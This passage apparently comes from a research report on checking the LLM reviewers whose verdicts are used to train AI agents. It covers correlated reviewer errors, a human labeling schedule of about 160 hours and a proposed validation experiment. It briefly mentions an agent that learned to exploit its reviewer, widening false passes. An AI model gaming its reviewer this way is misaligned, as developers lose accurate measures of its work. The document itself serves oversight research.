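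The software checks and LLM reviewers together matched the benchmark's final labels on 96% of runs, compared with 86% for the reviewers alone. But the final labels come from the same process, with people deciding only the doubtful cases. If the reviewers all confidently made the same mistake, it would become the final label and count as agreement. Asif and colleagues don't report how many runs people had to read.

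A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the 10,000-run example, suppose both reviewers have the same error rates and people read every run on which they disagree. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second one fails 640 of the 800 bad runs that the first one passed, so people find those 640 and miss 160. Reading all 1,850 disagreements would take 154 hours. If the second reviewer instead passes 600 of those 800 bad runs, people find only the other 200.

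People can check a random sample of the runs that both reviewers passed to estimate how often the reviewers make the same mistakes. Among 100 such runs, they would find about three bad ones if the mistakes were unrelated and about ten if the reviewers shared most of them. Without this sample, the developer would face the same verification bias described earlier for people who read only failed runs.

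### A review schedule

The schedule below is for an agent that trains on an LLM reviewer's verdicts. It assumes that reading a run takes five minutes, as in *Memento No More*.

| When | What people read | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Random runs by the starting agent | 500 | 42 |
| At three points during training | 200 random runs by a saved copy of the agent each time | 600 | 50 |
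| At the same three points | 100 runs with low confidence or disagreement each time | 300 | 25 |
| After training | Random runs by the finished agent | 500 | 42 |
| Total | | 1,900 | About 160 |

That is about four weeks of work for one person. Reading 10,000 runs once would take 833 hours, and training may produce many more runs.

The samples taken during training are meant to catch large changes in the reviewer's accuracy. With 200 labels, a developer would usually notice the average difference moving from −5 to −17 points, as it did when the agent learned to exploit the reviewer, but a move from −5 to −8 would be too small to distinguish from noise. If there is a large change, the developer should pause training and read the new false passes to see what they have in common.

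Doubtful runs and random runs should be kept separate. People can use the doubtful runs to improve the reviewer's prompt, correct rewards or write hints. The random runs should be used only for measurement, because a reviewer adjusted to fit them would look more accurate than it is. Doubtful runs can't be included in the estimate of the success rate unless the developer gives every run a known chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

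The hours depend heavily on the task. If each run took 20 minutes to read, the same schedule would take over 600 hours. A developer could save time by measuring less often or accepting less precision, but reusing old labels would be riskier. Software should flag every dangerous action, such as deleting records or sending out confidential files, for a person to check, because neither random sampling nor reviewer disagreement reliably finds rare mistakes.

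### Testing the schedule on a real training run

Ameur and colleagues say that their approach still needs testing on real agents with live LLM reviewers. Researchers could train an agent on a reviewer's verdicts, save five copies of the agent during training, and have people label 2,000 random runs from each copy. At five minutes a run, this labeling would take 833 hours. A second person should also label some of the runs to measure human error.

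The researchers could then hide most of the labels and test different schedules on the same data. They would correct each later copy's success rate using only the first copy's labels, then compare the result with corrections based on new samples of 100, 200 and 500 runs. They would also record how many false passes people found per hour of reading under each routing rule, and how many the rule missed because the reviewers were all confident and wrong.

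If the first copy's labels still gave success rates within 2 or 3 points of the full human results at the end of training, developers could label once and spend the rest of their time on doubtful runs. If the error grew, they could use its rate of growth to decide how often to label a new sample. The researchers should repeat the test with a reviewer that inspects files and records, since its error rates may change less as the agent learns.
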